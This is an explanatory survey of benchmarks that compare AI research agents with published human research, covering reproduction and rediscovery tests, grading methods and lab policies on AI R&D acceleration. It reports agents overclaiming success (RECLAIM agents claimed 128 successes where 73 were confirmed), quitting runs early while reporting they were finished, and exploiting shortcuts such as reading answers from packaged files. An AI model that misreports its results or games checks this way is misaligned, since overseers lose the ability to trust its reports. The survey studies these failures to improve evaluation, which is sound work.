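# Measuring AI research agents against published human research

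## How published research becomes a yardstick for AI agents

A research agent is a language model working on a research task, together with the software that lets it write and run code. The model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers), runs the commands in that text, feeds the output back to the model, and repeats this until the model stops or the time runs out. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines agents as language models "connected to tools and run in a loop".

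Published research provides one way to measure how good AI agents are at research. Papers record what researchers found, how well their methods worked and which earlier work they improved on. The builders of a benchmark (a set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring) can ask an agent to reproduce a known result, to reach it without seeing the answer, or to beat it, and then compare the agent's score with what humans achieved.

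### What happens in a benchmark run

A run consists of a task, a budget, a submission and a score. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from OpenAI, is a simple example. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent gets the competition's description and data, a machine with one graphics processor, and at most 24 hours. It must train a model and submit a file of predictions. It can check any number of times whether the file's format is valid, but the checks don't reveal a score. Afterwards, the grading code compares the predictions with the true answers.

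Those answers belong to a held-out test, which consists of data (or, in other benchmarks, workloads) that the builders use for the final score and the agent never sees. Kaggle competitions show why the test should stay hidden. A competition may have a public leaderboard, which contestants can check while they work, and a private one. Chan and colleagues found that submissions sometimes overfitted to the public leaderboard, meaning that contestants had tuned their models to the quirks of its data, so they compared agents with the private leaderboard instead. An agent that can try hundreds of variants overnight has even more opportunity to overfit than a person limited to five submissions a day.

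Builders also need rules, because an agent can produce correct predictions without doing good work. MLE-bench prohibits agents from writing in predictions from memory or looking up solutions online. A language model checks the logs for violations, and a plagiarism detector compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks from the competition. Similarity above 60% disqualifies the attempt. A protocol is frozen when builders fix the data, budget, metric and rules before any agent runs, so that they can't adjust the test after seeing which agents are winning.

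An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. When Chan and colleagues ran the same model in three harnesses, two tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full 24 hours. The third kept prompting the model to try again.

### Why people measure this

AI laboratories want to automate their own research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own measurements, it already has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

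AI that speeds up AI research brings better AI sooner, which may speed up the research again, and this feedback loop worries people both inside and outside AI companies. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from the independent evaluator METR, points to economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules as the company described its acceleration in September 2026.

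Laboratories' safety policies therefore list the automation of research as a capability to watch for. Chan and colleagues offered MLE-bench as a measure for the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. In March 2025 the company distinguished two thresholds for AI research, full automation of entry-level research work and a dramatic acceleration of progress. It has since revised the wording. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that the July 2026 version sets the acceleration threshold at capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

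It is hard for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic has reached that point. The company has written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A public benchmark measures something much narrower than the speed of a whole laboratory, but other people can inspect the tasks and run them again on the next model.

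### What to compare an agent with

The simplest yardstick is an answer key. Benchmark builders write questions whose answers they know and count how many the agent gets right. Scoring this way is easy and exact, but it only works for questions with settled answers, and the count alone doesn't show how a skilled person would have done.

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents with people directly by giving both the same tasks. It contains seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, which 61 human experts tackled in 71 eight-hour attempts. The problems were feasible in that time, since 82% of attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or exceeded the strong solutions that the benchmark's builders had prepared.

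The comparison between agents and human experts depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Wijk and colleagues let both sides divide their hours among separate attempts and keep the best, so the human score at 32 hours is the best of four eight-hour attempts. It doesn't show what one person could do with four days on the same problem, which would allow time to drop a bad idea and build on a better one.

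These numbers describe the agents available when the tests were run. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who found no later rerun of the comparison, argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and that almost all published tests of research agents concern models that newer ones have since replaced. METR also added RE-Bench to a larger collection of tasks, but reported that by January 2026 even an updated version of that collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Testing agents on harder problems in the way RE-Bench did would require many hours of expert labour. The original seven problems already took 568 hours, and a comparison on month-long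 projects would take far more.

A competition leaderboard avoids this expense, because the humans have already done the work, often over weeks or months. MLE-bench awards an agent bronze, silver or gold according to where it would have placed. In a contest with a thousand teams or more, bronze requires a place in the top 10%. But the agents don't work under the same conditions as the original contestants. Kaggle often keeps its test data secret even after a competition ends, so Chan and colleagues had to make new test sets from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. They checked that gold-medal and sample submissions scored consistently with the old leaderboard, but the two tests are still not identical. The agents also have newer tools than the contestants had. And a Kaggle competition begins with a clear problem, clean data and an agreed metric, whereas in real AI research, as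 Chan and colleagues point out, finding the dataset and the metric is often part of the problem.

The published literature is the largest yardstick of the four. It contains years of work by many people on questions they chose because they wanted the answers, and much of it reports numerical results, such as the accuracy a method reached on a particular dataset. The reference result is the published human result against which an agent's result is compared. The state of the art, or SOTA, is the best result published for a task as of a stated date. The date is essential because a method that beats the SOTA of 2023 may be well behind that of 2026.

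Some published results are hard even for people to reproduce. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite one study in which researchers could reproduce the results of only 26% of 204 papers from the journal *Science*, and another in which one person rebuilt the work in 63.5% of 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone. When an agent misses the reference result, it may have failed, or the paper may have left out something essential. Papers also seldom record how many failed attempts came before the one that worked, so evaluators can rarely give an agent the same budget the original researchers had.

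Another problem is contamination, the presence of a task's answer in the model's training data. The human experts in RE-Bench had not seen their problems before, but a language model may have trained on the paper whose result it is supposed to find, along with the code, the blog post and later papers that explain the method. For example, in early experiments Chan and colleagues found that one base model could reproduce several rows of a well-known Kaggle competition's dataset after seeing the first few.

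They looked for the effect of such memories in two ways. First, they measured how familiar GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, was with each competition by computing the average probability it gave to each successive word fragment of the competition's page and most popular discussion posts. The model did not perform better on the competitions it was more familiar with. Then they rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, and the model did about as well as before. They did not guarantee the same results for later models, and they admitted that reuse of a high-level strategy is difficult to detect. This is a serious problem for a benchmark made from papers, since the high-level strategy is often a paper's whole contribution.

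Builders can instead choose papers published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. This works until the next model has a later cutoff. Some builders test for memorisation directly by asking the model about the paper's method before it starts work.

### Four things to ask of an agent

Suppose a team publishes a paper in 2024 about recognising birds by their song. The best earlier program names the right species in 60% of recordings from an unfamiliar forest. The team mixes the noise of rain and wind into the training recordings, and accuracy rises to 70%. They also run an ablation, a control experiment that removes one part of a method to see whether that part matters. Without the added noise, accuracy drops to 61%. Benchmark builders could use this paper in four ways.

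Evaluators could give the agent the paper and ask it to obtain the 70% result. This is called reproduction, which means obtaining a published result from a description of the method or from its code. It takes careful reading, working code and sensible guesses about details the paper omits. Contamination matters less here than in other tests because the agent is given the answer anyway. For the same reason, a perfect score doesn't show that the agent could have thought of adding rain.

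Benchmark designers could withhold the paper and give the agent only its research question, such as why birdsong recognisers do badly in a new forest and what helps. The agent then has to design the experiments and draw the conclusion itself. If it reaches the published finding without simply remembering the paper, that is rediscovery. Scoring is harder than for reproduction because somebody must decide whether two conclusions written in different words agree. The agent might also find, correctly, that differences between microphones matter more than rain, and a grader who knows only the paper would mark it wrong.

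Or they could ask for a better recogniser. The agent gets the earlier program, the training data and a frozen protocol, with instructions to raise accuracy as far as it can. The 60% program is the starting point, the earlier method or code from which the agent must improve. In the strict form of the task the builders keep both the 70% and the method behind it to themselves, as a hidden reference. The natural measure is then the share of the gap closed, the agent's improvement over the starting point divided by the reference's improvement over it:

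share of the gap closed = (agent's result − starting point) ÷ (reference result − starting point)

An agent that reaches 67% has closed (67 − 60) ÷ (70 − 60) = 0.7 of the gap. The share is 1 at 70%, where the agent matches the paper, 1.2 at 72%, where it beats the paper, and −0.2 at 58%, where it has made the starting result worse. The formula also works for quantities that should go down. If the paper cut the error rate from 40% to 30% and the agent cut it to 33%, the share is (33 − 40) ÷ (30 − 40) = 0.7. Chan and colleagues used a ratio of this type in their test of familiarity, with Kaggle's sample submission as the bottom of the scale and the gold-medal score as the top.

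The ratio puts tasks as different as birdsong and protein folding on one scale, but it can mislead when the paper's improvement is small. If the paper had raised accuracy from 60% to only 60.5%, an agent that reached 61% by luck would score 2, and a few such tasks can distort an average. Equal shares of a gap can also differ in difficulty, since the last part is often the hardest to close.

Most importantly, the ratio measures how far the agent got but not the method it used. Our agent at 72% may have discovered something about birdsong. It may equally have trained a larger network for longer, or combined three tricks that every practitioner knows. Until someone reads the code and runs ablations, skill at optimising a number can look a lot like the ability to find something new.

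Finally, the builders could ask a question that the paper left open, such as how to recognise species with fewer than ten recordings. If nobody has answered it, no answer can have leaked into the training data, but the builders also have no reference result to divide by. A computer can check some answers, such as formal proofs. For most others, experts have to judge whether the answer is right and search the literature to confirm that the question was open.

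## Reproducing a paper from its text or code: PaperBench, CORE-Bench and RECLAIM

Reproduction tests differ mainly in how much of the original work the agent receives. In the easiest tests, the agent has the original code and data and only needs to get the code running, which agents now do almost perfectly. In the hardest, it has only the text of the paper and must write everything else itself. Agents still usually fail at these, though some of the failures are due to problems with the papers.

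### Running the authors' code

Old research code often breaks because its authors didn't record which software library versions they used, or because the libraries no longer work on new hardware. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) collected studies of attempts to reproduce papers whose data and code are available. The failures ranged from 3 of 17 papers in a medicine study to 39 of 41 in a geoscience study.

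CORE-Bench uses 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. All come from CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish code packaged with its data and the software needed to run it. Each paper yields three tasks, one at each difficulty level, for a total of 270. At the Easy level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the right values in it. At the Medium level, it gets a Dockerfile, which a computer can use to rebuild the original software environment. At the Hard level, it gets the code and a file of instructions, so it must install the software and work out which command to run.

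The agent then answers questions about the output, such as how accurate a neural network was after ten passes through its training data. It has to read some answers off a plot. The agent passes a task only if it gets every question right. To allow for randomness, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and computed a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of another run should fall. Any answer inside the interval counts as correct.

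In September 2024 the best agent on CORE-Bench, built on GPT-4o, passed 60% of the Easy tasks and 21% of the Hard ones. Fifteen months later the benchmark's maintainers declared it solved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% on the Hard tasks in the maintainers' own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and it scored 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the maintainers also checked its failures by hand. They found that eight answers marked wrong were right, and that one task had become impossible because the paper's dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95%.

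Some of the grading errors came from the prediction intervals. Where the three trial runs had given exactly the same number, the interval had no width, so a correct answer was marked wrong if it differed by a tiny rounding error. Nobody had noticed this while the best agents were scoring around 20%, because they seldom got far enough to be affected.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, reviewed the logs of strong agents and found more problems. Of the 45 Hard tasks in the test set, 15 contained errors, which can lower scores, and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file already in the package, which can raise them. They fixed or removed these tasks and added new ones. On the resulting set of 39, the best agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%. Two agents also scored 100% on 19 tasks drawn mostly from other fields,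 including physics and engineering. So agents can run code of this sort, and the shortcuts don't explain their high scores.

The choice of harness still made a large difference, and no single harness was best. Opus 4.6 got its perfect score in CORE-Agent, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored only 51%. GPT-5.4 scored 95% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI. Nadgir and colleagues traced part of the variation to what agents did when a paper's code broke. Attempts to find and fix the specific fault succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% when agents abandoned the code and rewrote it.

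They also tested whether agents help people with this work. Five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, and each was randomly assigned which papers to do with an agent (GPT-5.4) and which to do without any generative AI. Across 50 sessions, working without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the aided ones did. In 19 of the 25 aided sessions, however, the person only started the agent, which then did all the work.

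This was a small study, and the participants were also its authors. It measured time, not whether the reproductions were correct, because nobody had verified what the code should produce. But it suggests that when released code is in reasonable condition, an agent is already useful to a trained person and can often do the work alone.

### Rebuilding the work from the text

In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an agent has to reproduce a paper by writing the code from scratch. The 20 papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had selected all of them for special presentation. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It can browse the web, but it may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's reproduction. It has to submit its code with a script that runs all the experiments. The evaluators run that script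 on a fresh machine so that they can tell newly produced results from numbers the agent has written into a file.

A paper contains many results, so almost every agent would fail if it were graded only pass or fail on the whole paper. Starace and colleagues therefore worked with an author of each paper to write a rubric, which is a tree of requirements. The top requirement is to reproduce the paper's whole contribution, and it is divided into smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final items, each of which requires correct code, evidence that the code ran, or a result that matches the paper. The agent passes or fails each item, and the score of every branch is the weighted average of the items and branches below it.

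Suppose the rubric for the imaginary birdsong paper gives a weight of 3 to the main experiment, in which added noise raises accuracy to 70%, and a weight of 1 to the ablation. Each has three equally weighted items, for the code, the run and the result. An agent writes correct code for both experiments but only runs the main one, and gets 63% accuracy instead of 70%. It passes two of the three items on the main experiment and one of the three on the ablation, so it scores (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) ÷ 4, or 58%, without reproducing either result.

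In early 2025 the best agent on PaperBench, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13%. Most models stopped long before the time limit, reporting that they were either finished or stuck, and o1 scored 24% in a harness that kept it from finishing early. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had, or were studying for, PhDs in machine learning. Three of them attempted each paper, and the best attempt continued for longer. On three papers, the best human attempts reached 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for o1. The agent was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour.

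These scores are out of date, and later ones are hard to compare with them. LLM Stats' *PaperBench Leaderboard* lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It doesn't specify whether this score is for the full test or for PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that skips running the code and counts only the code items. The difference matters, since o1 scored 43% on Code-Dev. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex, a later coding model, on a version with only ten papers.

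*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the company UniPat AI, is a better guide to current agents. It has 93 tasks, each built around one key experiment from a different paper, in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. Most of the experiments need specialist simulation software. The agent gets the paper, a specification of what to reproduce and the software, with a time limit of 4 to 72 hours. As in PaperBench, the evaluators rerun its work from scratch and score the results against a rubric. The rubric items cover modelling (whether the agent set up the right physical system), execution (whether the simulation ran properly) and validation (whether the results support the paper's claim).

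OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the ten agents, with an average score of 59%. Wu and colleagues count a paper as fully reproduced only if the agent scores above 90%, which GPT-6 Astra did on 13 of the 93 tasks (14%). On 71 of the tasks, no agent fully reproduced the paper. The agents earned, on average, about 62% of the marks for each of modelling and execution, and 43% for validation. Even when an agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, it fully reproduced the paper only 17% of the time.

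One example is GPT-6 Astra's failed attempt to simulate a set of eight small antennas inside a phone. *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！* (Huang, 2026), a Chinese news article about the benchmark, reports that the agent worked for nearly three hours and its simulations ran properly. But the agent had copied a crucial dimension from the paper into its parameter file without applying it to the shape that the software simulated, so it calculated the properties of the wrong antenna.

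The averages combine very different results across fields, from 84% in computational materials science to 34% for a class of radio-frequency filters. Wu and colleagues compare the agents with each other, not with specialists working under the same limits, so it is hard to know how much of the gap a good antenna engineer would close in the same few hours.

### What happens when the authors release less

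CORE-Bench supplies the code for every paper, while PaperBench supplies none. A benchmark can also vary the amount of help deliberately, as the NanoGPT speedrun benchmark does with hints at different levels of detail. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the amount of help instead depends on what each paper's authors made public. *RECLAIM* sorts 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, on that basis.

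Before any agent ran, RECLAIM set one number to reproduce for each paper, along with a tolerance and a limit on computing time. It aimed for the experiment that needs the least computing but still supports the paper's main claim. For example, one paper proposes a way to adapt an image-recognition model with less computation, and the number to reproduce is the method's 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four agents tested.

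| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent must do | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained weights | Run or evaluate the released model | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model, then evaluate it | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Reimplement | Data only | Write the method from the paper's text | 4 of 33 (12%) |

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so if they are released, the agent doesn't have to train the model. A different agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, did slightly better on the Reimplement tier, with 15%.

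Chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 41% to 12%, but it could explain the step from Run to Retrain. The tiers also contain different papers, and authors who publish no code may write less complete papers. If so, the missing code explains only part of the drop.

Strong agents differed from weak ones mostly in how often they got at least a partial result, and much less in how often they fully reproduced a paper. On the Retrain tier, Muse Spark 1.2 obtained at least a partial result on 23 of 33 papers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 22, while the weakest agent did so on 9. Full reproduction rates on that tier ranged only from 15% to 27%. In 37 of the 132 Retrain attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the tolerance, which suggests that getting a method to work is a different problem from getting it to work as well as the paper reports.

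It is not clear that more computing time would have helped, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. On the papers that needed the most computation, agents used 6% of their budget and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually compared it with a figure in the paper before starting a long run.

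Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the percentages probably understate what the best agents of September 2026 could do. Weaker models may also partly explain why RECLAIM's Run tier looks so much harder than CORE-Bench, even though agents have working code in both. But CORE-Bench checks answers against the output its builders got when they ran the code, while RECLAIM checks them against the number printed in the paper.

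### When the paper is at fault

That number may be impossible to obtain. Siegel and colleagues looked at a 2022 event in which independent researchers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers. The researchers fully reproduced only 18 of the 28 papers that came with code and data. For six of the others, talking to the authors didn't solve the problem.

CORE-Bench excludes irreproducible papers by including only those whose code the builders could run themselves, in under 45 minutes and with stable results. Siegel and colleagues saw no need for irreproducible papers because they wanted to measure whether agents can run code, not whether papers are correct. That is reasonable, but it makes the benchmark easier than reproducing papers from the wider literature. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, call this a clear selection bias.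 A score of 100% on CORE-Bench is therefore weak evidence that an agent could reproduce an arbitrary paper with linked code.

Starace and colleagues asked the original authors to clarify gaps in the PaperBench papers, but found that the authors' own code was often incomplete or had bugs, and didn't expect it to earn a perfect score. The realistic maximum on PaperBench is therefore probably below 100%, by an unknown amount. In PaperBenchX, an expert first builds a working version of each experiment with the same software and within the same resource limits. This takes about ten hours of expert time per task, including writing and checking the rubric, but it gives much better grounds for attributing a failure to the agent.

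RECLAIM has no such human reproduction. In 76 of its 400 attempts, an agent ran the experiment faithfully but didn't match the paper's number. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell which of these mismatches came from agent errors and which from randomness, different hardware or the paper itself. The mismatches outnumber the 73 successes. They also found seven papers whose text contradicted the released model's documentation or settings. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who had agents reproduce social-science results, likewise traced failures both to the agents and to papers that left out necessary details.

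REPRO-Bench (Alizadeh et al.) instead tests whether an agent can judge how well a social-science paper's main findings reproduce, on a scale from 1 to 4. This seems closer to what a careful scientist does with a suspicious result. In the other benchmarks, an agent can't get full marks for correctly concluding that a reported number is wrong.

### Grading by a language model

Human grading of a single PaperBench submission took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues had a language model do it for about $66 per submission. On submissions that people had already graded, this judge achieved an F1 score of 0.83. F1 penalises both undeserved passes and undeserved failures; a perfect score is 1, and random guessing got 0.49. Errors on individual items matter less because a PaperBench score averages hundreds of them, so mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Mistakes in the same direction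 would still bias the results. For example, a judge that overrates neat code would inflate scores.

In RECLAIM, the language model decides whether a whole attempt succeeded, so each grading error matters more. Three people graded the same runs without seeing the model's verdicts, which had an F1 score of 0.82 against the human grades. If the people passed about as many runs as the model did, they rejected about 13 of its 73 successes and accepted about 13 runs that it had failed. The large drop between tiers would probably remain after correcting errors of that size, but small differences between agents might not.

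The graders in all three benchmarks use evidence beyond the agent's own account. RECLAIM's grader checks each reported number against the logs, can recompute results from saved files, and gives zero to an agent that copied the number from the paper. PaperBenchX combines its language-model grader with automatic checks of units and numerical tolerances. However, that grader is GPT-5.6-sol, which is also one of the ten agents under test, and models may grade work that resembles their own more leniently. CORE-Bench showed that grading by an exact rule instead of a language model can also produce wrong grades.

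### Is reproduction a step towards research?

Siegel and colleagues argue that agents must be able to reproduce existing work before they can do new research, and that reproduction is the easier task. New research builds on old results, and researchers usually have to rerun earlier methods to compare their own with them. On this view, an agent that scores badly on reproduction can't do new research, though a good score doesn't show that it can.

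It is hard to dispute that reproduction isn't sufficient, since an agent can score 100% on CORE-Bench without ever forming a hypothesis.

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, think reproduction and research are closer than this suggests, because whoever reproduces a paper has to guess at the details it leaves out and test those guesses. They trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct a coding agent based on GPT-5.5 in recreating figures that they had removed from machine-learning papers. On papers about AI in the natural sciences, which it had not trained on, Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks. So practice at filling gaps seems to carry over to another field. But the new tasks were still reproductions, in which the agent was given the claim and most of the method, and it is not yet known whether the same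 training helps an agent find a claim of its own.

The "necessary" half of the argument is weaker. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a field or topic and access to the literature, but no scientific ideas. The agents wrote research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and the two researchers have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. The agents did not have to pass a reproduction test first. Within weeks of that work, the best agent on PaperBenchX fully reproduced 14% of its tasks. The two results are compatible, because proving a theorem requires understanding earlier proofs but no skill with antenna software.

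The argument is stronger for experimental research. Suppose an agent invents a new birdsong recogniser that is right 58% of the time. It reruns the earlier program for comparison, but sets it up incorrectly and gets 50% instead of the published 60%. The agent will report an eight-point improvement when its method is two points worse than the old one.

An agent also has to recognize when its own results are wrong, and RECLAIM gives some reason to doubt that agents can. The four agents claimed 128 successful attempts in total, while the grader confirmed 73. The weakest agent claimed 43 successes and had 10, while the strongest claimed 19 and had 27. They made these errors even though the paper gave the correct result, which they wouldn't have in a new experiment.

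## Rediscovering a paper's findings from its question: FIRE-Bench and ResearchClawBench

In a rediscovery test, the agent gets a paper's question but not its answer. The test's builders can grade the agent's conclusions against the published ones, which takes far less work than checking a new claim.

### How FIRE-Bench turns a paper into a question

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks made from recent papers about how language models behave. Their questions include whether a model can correct its own reasoning without outside help, and whether it favours certain positions in a multiple-choice list. All the papers use public data and models, and their core experiments take less than 24 hours on modest hardware.

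A language model breaks each paper into a tree of research problems. The root is the paper's overall question, the branches are narrower questions, and each leaf is one experiment, with its dataset, method, outcome measure and published result. Wang and colleagues pick a leaf with one of the paper's main results and go up one level. The agent receives the question at that level, the dataset and the evaluation criteria, but not the experimental design or the conclusion.

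A leaf already specifies the whole experiment, so an agent given one would only have to write the code, much as in PaperBench. The root is so broad that an agent could do sensible work for hours without getting close to the result it is graded against.

One task comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a paper on how well language models use long texts. The agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on the position of the relevant information, using questions whose answer is in one of several documents. It has to think of moving the relevant document through the list while keeping everything else the same. *Lost in the Middle* found a U-shaped curve, with models doing best when the document came first or last and worst when it was in the middle.

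### Matching the conclusions claim by claim

After the run, another language model splits the agent's conclusion and the corresponding passage of the paper into single claims and checks which of them agree. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper. Recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

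Suppose the result of the imaginary birdsong paper consists of four claims. Recognisers lose accuracy in an unfamiliar forest, background noise causes most of the loss, training with added rain and wind recovers much of it, and quiet species benefit most. An agent reports five claims, three of which match the paper's first three. It also reports that loud species benefit most, which contradicts the paper, and that differences between microphones matter, which the paper never examined. Its precision is 3/5, or 0.6, and its recall is 3/4, or 0.75. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67, or 67 on FIRE-Bench's 100-point scale.

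F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent can't score well by listing every finding it can think of, which would ruin its precision, or by making one safe claim, which would ruin its recall. Wang and colleagues had people check about a third of the reference cases, and the automatic grading agreed fairly well with their judgments, with an F1 of 0.89.

### Where the agents of 2025 went wrong

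Wang and colleagues ran four agents three times on each task in August 2025. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average F1 of 46.7. Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9. OpenHands, an open-source harness, scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with the smaller o4-mini. On ten further papers about computer vision and the workings of neural networks, all three agents tested averaged below 25.

An agent's score on the same task could vary widely from run to run. On the task of finding out whether models can tell an evaluation from real use, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and one zero would give. A single run would not have shown how far to trust the agent's answer.

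These results are now mostly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues' website lists scores only for the original four agents, and the ICML 2026 version of the paper reports the same runs. Much stronger models have come out since, and their scores on FIRE-Bench are unknown.

The error analysis may be less out of date than the scores. For each wrong or missing claim, the researchers had a language model suggest where in the agent's work the mistake began, then reviewed its suggestions. According to the website, 73.6% of errors began in planning, 17.8% in analysis of the results, 5.6% in running the experiments and 3.0% in writing the code.

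Agents made a planning error on a task about racial bias in medical predictions. The original researchers removed every indication of race from patients' notes, then added back a single racial label and compared the model's predictions. Since nothing else changed, any difference had to come from the label. The agents instead added labels to notes that still contained other clues about the patient's background, so their comparisons couldn't isolate the effect of race. Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 scored zero in all three runs, although their code worked. Agents did much better where the question largely determines the experiment, with a best score of 91.7 on *Lost in the Middle*.

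The models may also have scored high on that task because they already knew the result of *Lost in the Middle*, which first appeared in 2023. To look for contamination, Wang and colleagues compared scores on tasks of similar difficulty from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff and found no consistent advantage for the older papers. With GPT-5 in OpenHands, for example, the score on medium-difficulty tasks fell from 44.5 before the cutoff to 23.1 after it, but on hard tasks it rose from 22.6 to 31.0. Each of these groups has only five to seven tasks, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. The researchers also did not block the original papers online, though they saw no sign in the logs that any agent had looked one up.

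### ResearchClawBench and its scale

Most runs on FIRE-Bench finished within an hour. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, applies the same idea to larger problems in ten fields: astronomy, chemistry, Earth science, energy, information science, life science, materials, mathematics, neuroscience and physics. Experts chose 40 published papers and turned each into a task. The agent gets a description of the problem, the raw data and some related literature, but not the target paper, and has to produce code, figures and a research report.

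One astronomy task concerns ultralight bosons, which are hypothetical particles. If they existed with certain masses, they would slow the spin of black holes, so a black hole that still spins fast rules those masses out. The agent gets thousands of estimates of the mass and spin of two black holes. It must work out which particle masses these estimates exclude, then set limits on how strongly the particles can interact with one another.

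For each task, experts wrote a rubric by dividing the hidden paper's main content into weighted items, some about its text and some about its figures. A language model (GPT-5.1) scores the agent's report on each item. A score of 50 means the agent's evidence is as good as the paper's, and a higher score means it is better, either because the agent got a better number or because it gave a more complete explanation.

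A score of 50 therefore corresponds to 1 in the share of the gap closed. But the scale has no measured starting point, and the score is a model's judgment instead of a ratio of two results, so an agent that scores 25 has not necessarily closed half the gap.

No agent averaged close to 50. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 21.5, and Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 18.4. Choosing the best agent for each task after the fact raises the average only to about 25. Scores also varied by field. Claude Code averaged 32.3 in physics and 5.5 in neuroscience.

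The laboratory also tested 17 models in a deliberately simple harness, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with 20.7. Opus 4.6 scored 19.9, almost as much as it did in Claude Code. Changing the harness had nearly doubled one model's score on CORE-Bench, but the challenge there was getting code to run. A better harness seems to help much less when an agent has chosen the wrong analysis.

The reports looked much better than they were. In a separate rating of professionalism, every agent scored above 70 out of 100, and such ratings had little relation to the rubric scores. The more common problems were using a different procedure from the paper's, producing evidence that didn't match, and missing the central mechanism. Few problems came from agents failing to run anything.

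In one physics task, for example, the agent had to estimate the fidelity of a quantum computer, meaning how closely its noisy output matches the ideal output. The best agent scored 27.45. It found the most obvious pattern in the data, that fidelity falls as the computation gets longer, but it didn't carry out several of the paper's cross-checks or build the paper's model of how errors accumulate from one operation to the next.

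According to *ResearchClawBench*, a score above 50 suggests that an agent can produce the kind of evidence that leads to discoveries, but confirming that any particular result is a discovery would require separate verification. The paper also lists as a limitation that rubrics built around existing papers are not reliable enough to evaluate truly new conclusions. So far, no system has averaged more than 38.3 in any field, well below 50.

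### Splitting a finding into sub-discoveries

FIRE-Bench and ResearchClawBench both suggest that agents' main weakness is in choosing and interpreting experiments. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried to address this by changing how agents work together. Their system, Station, puts six agents in a simulated research community. Three run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments, write to one another and publish papers that later agents can build on.

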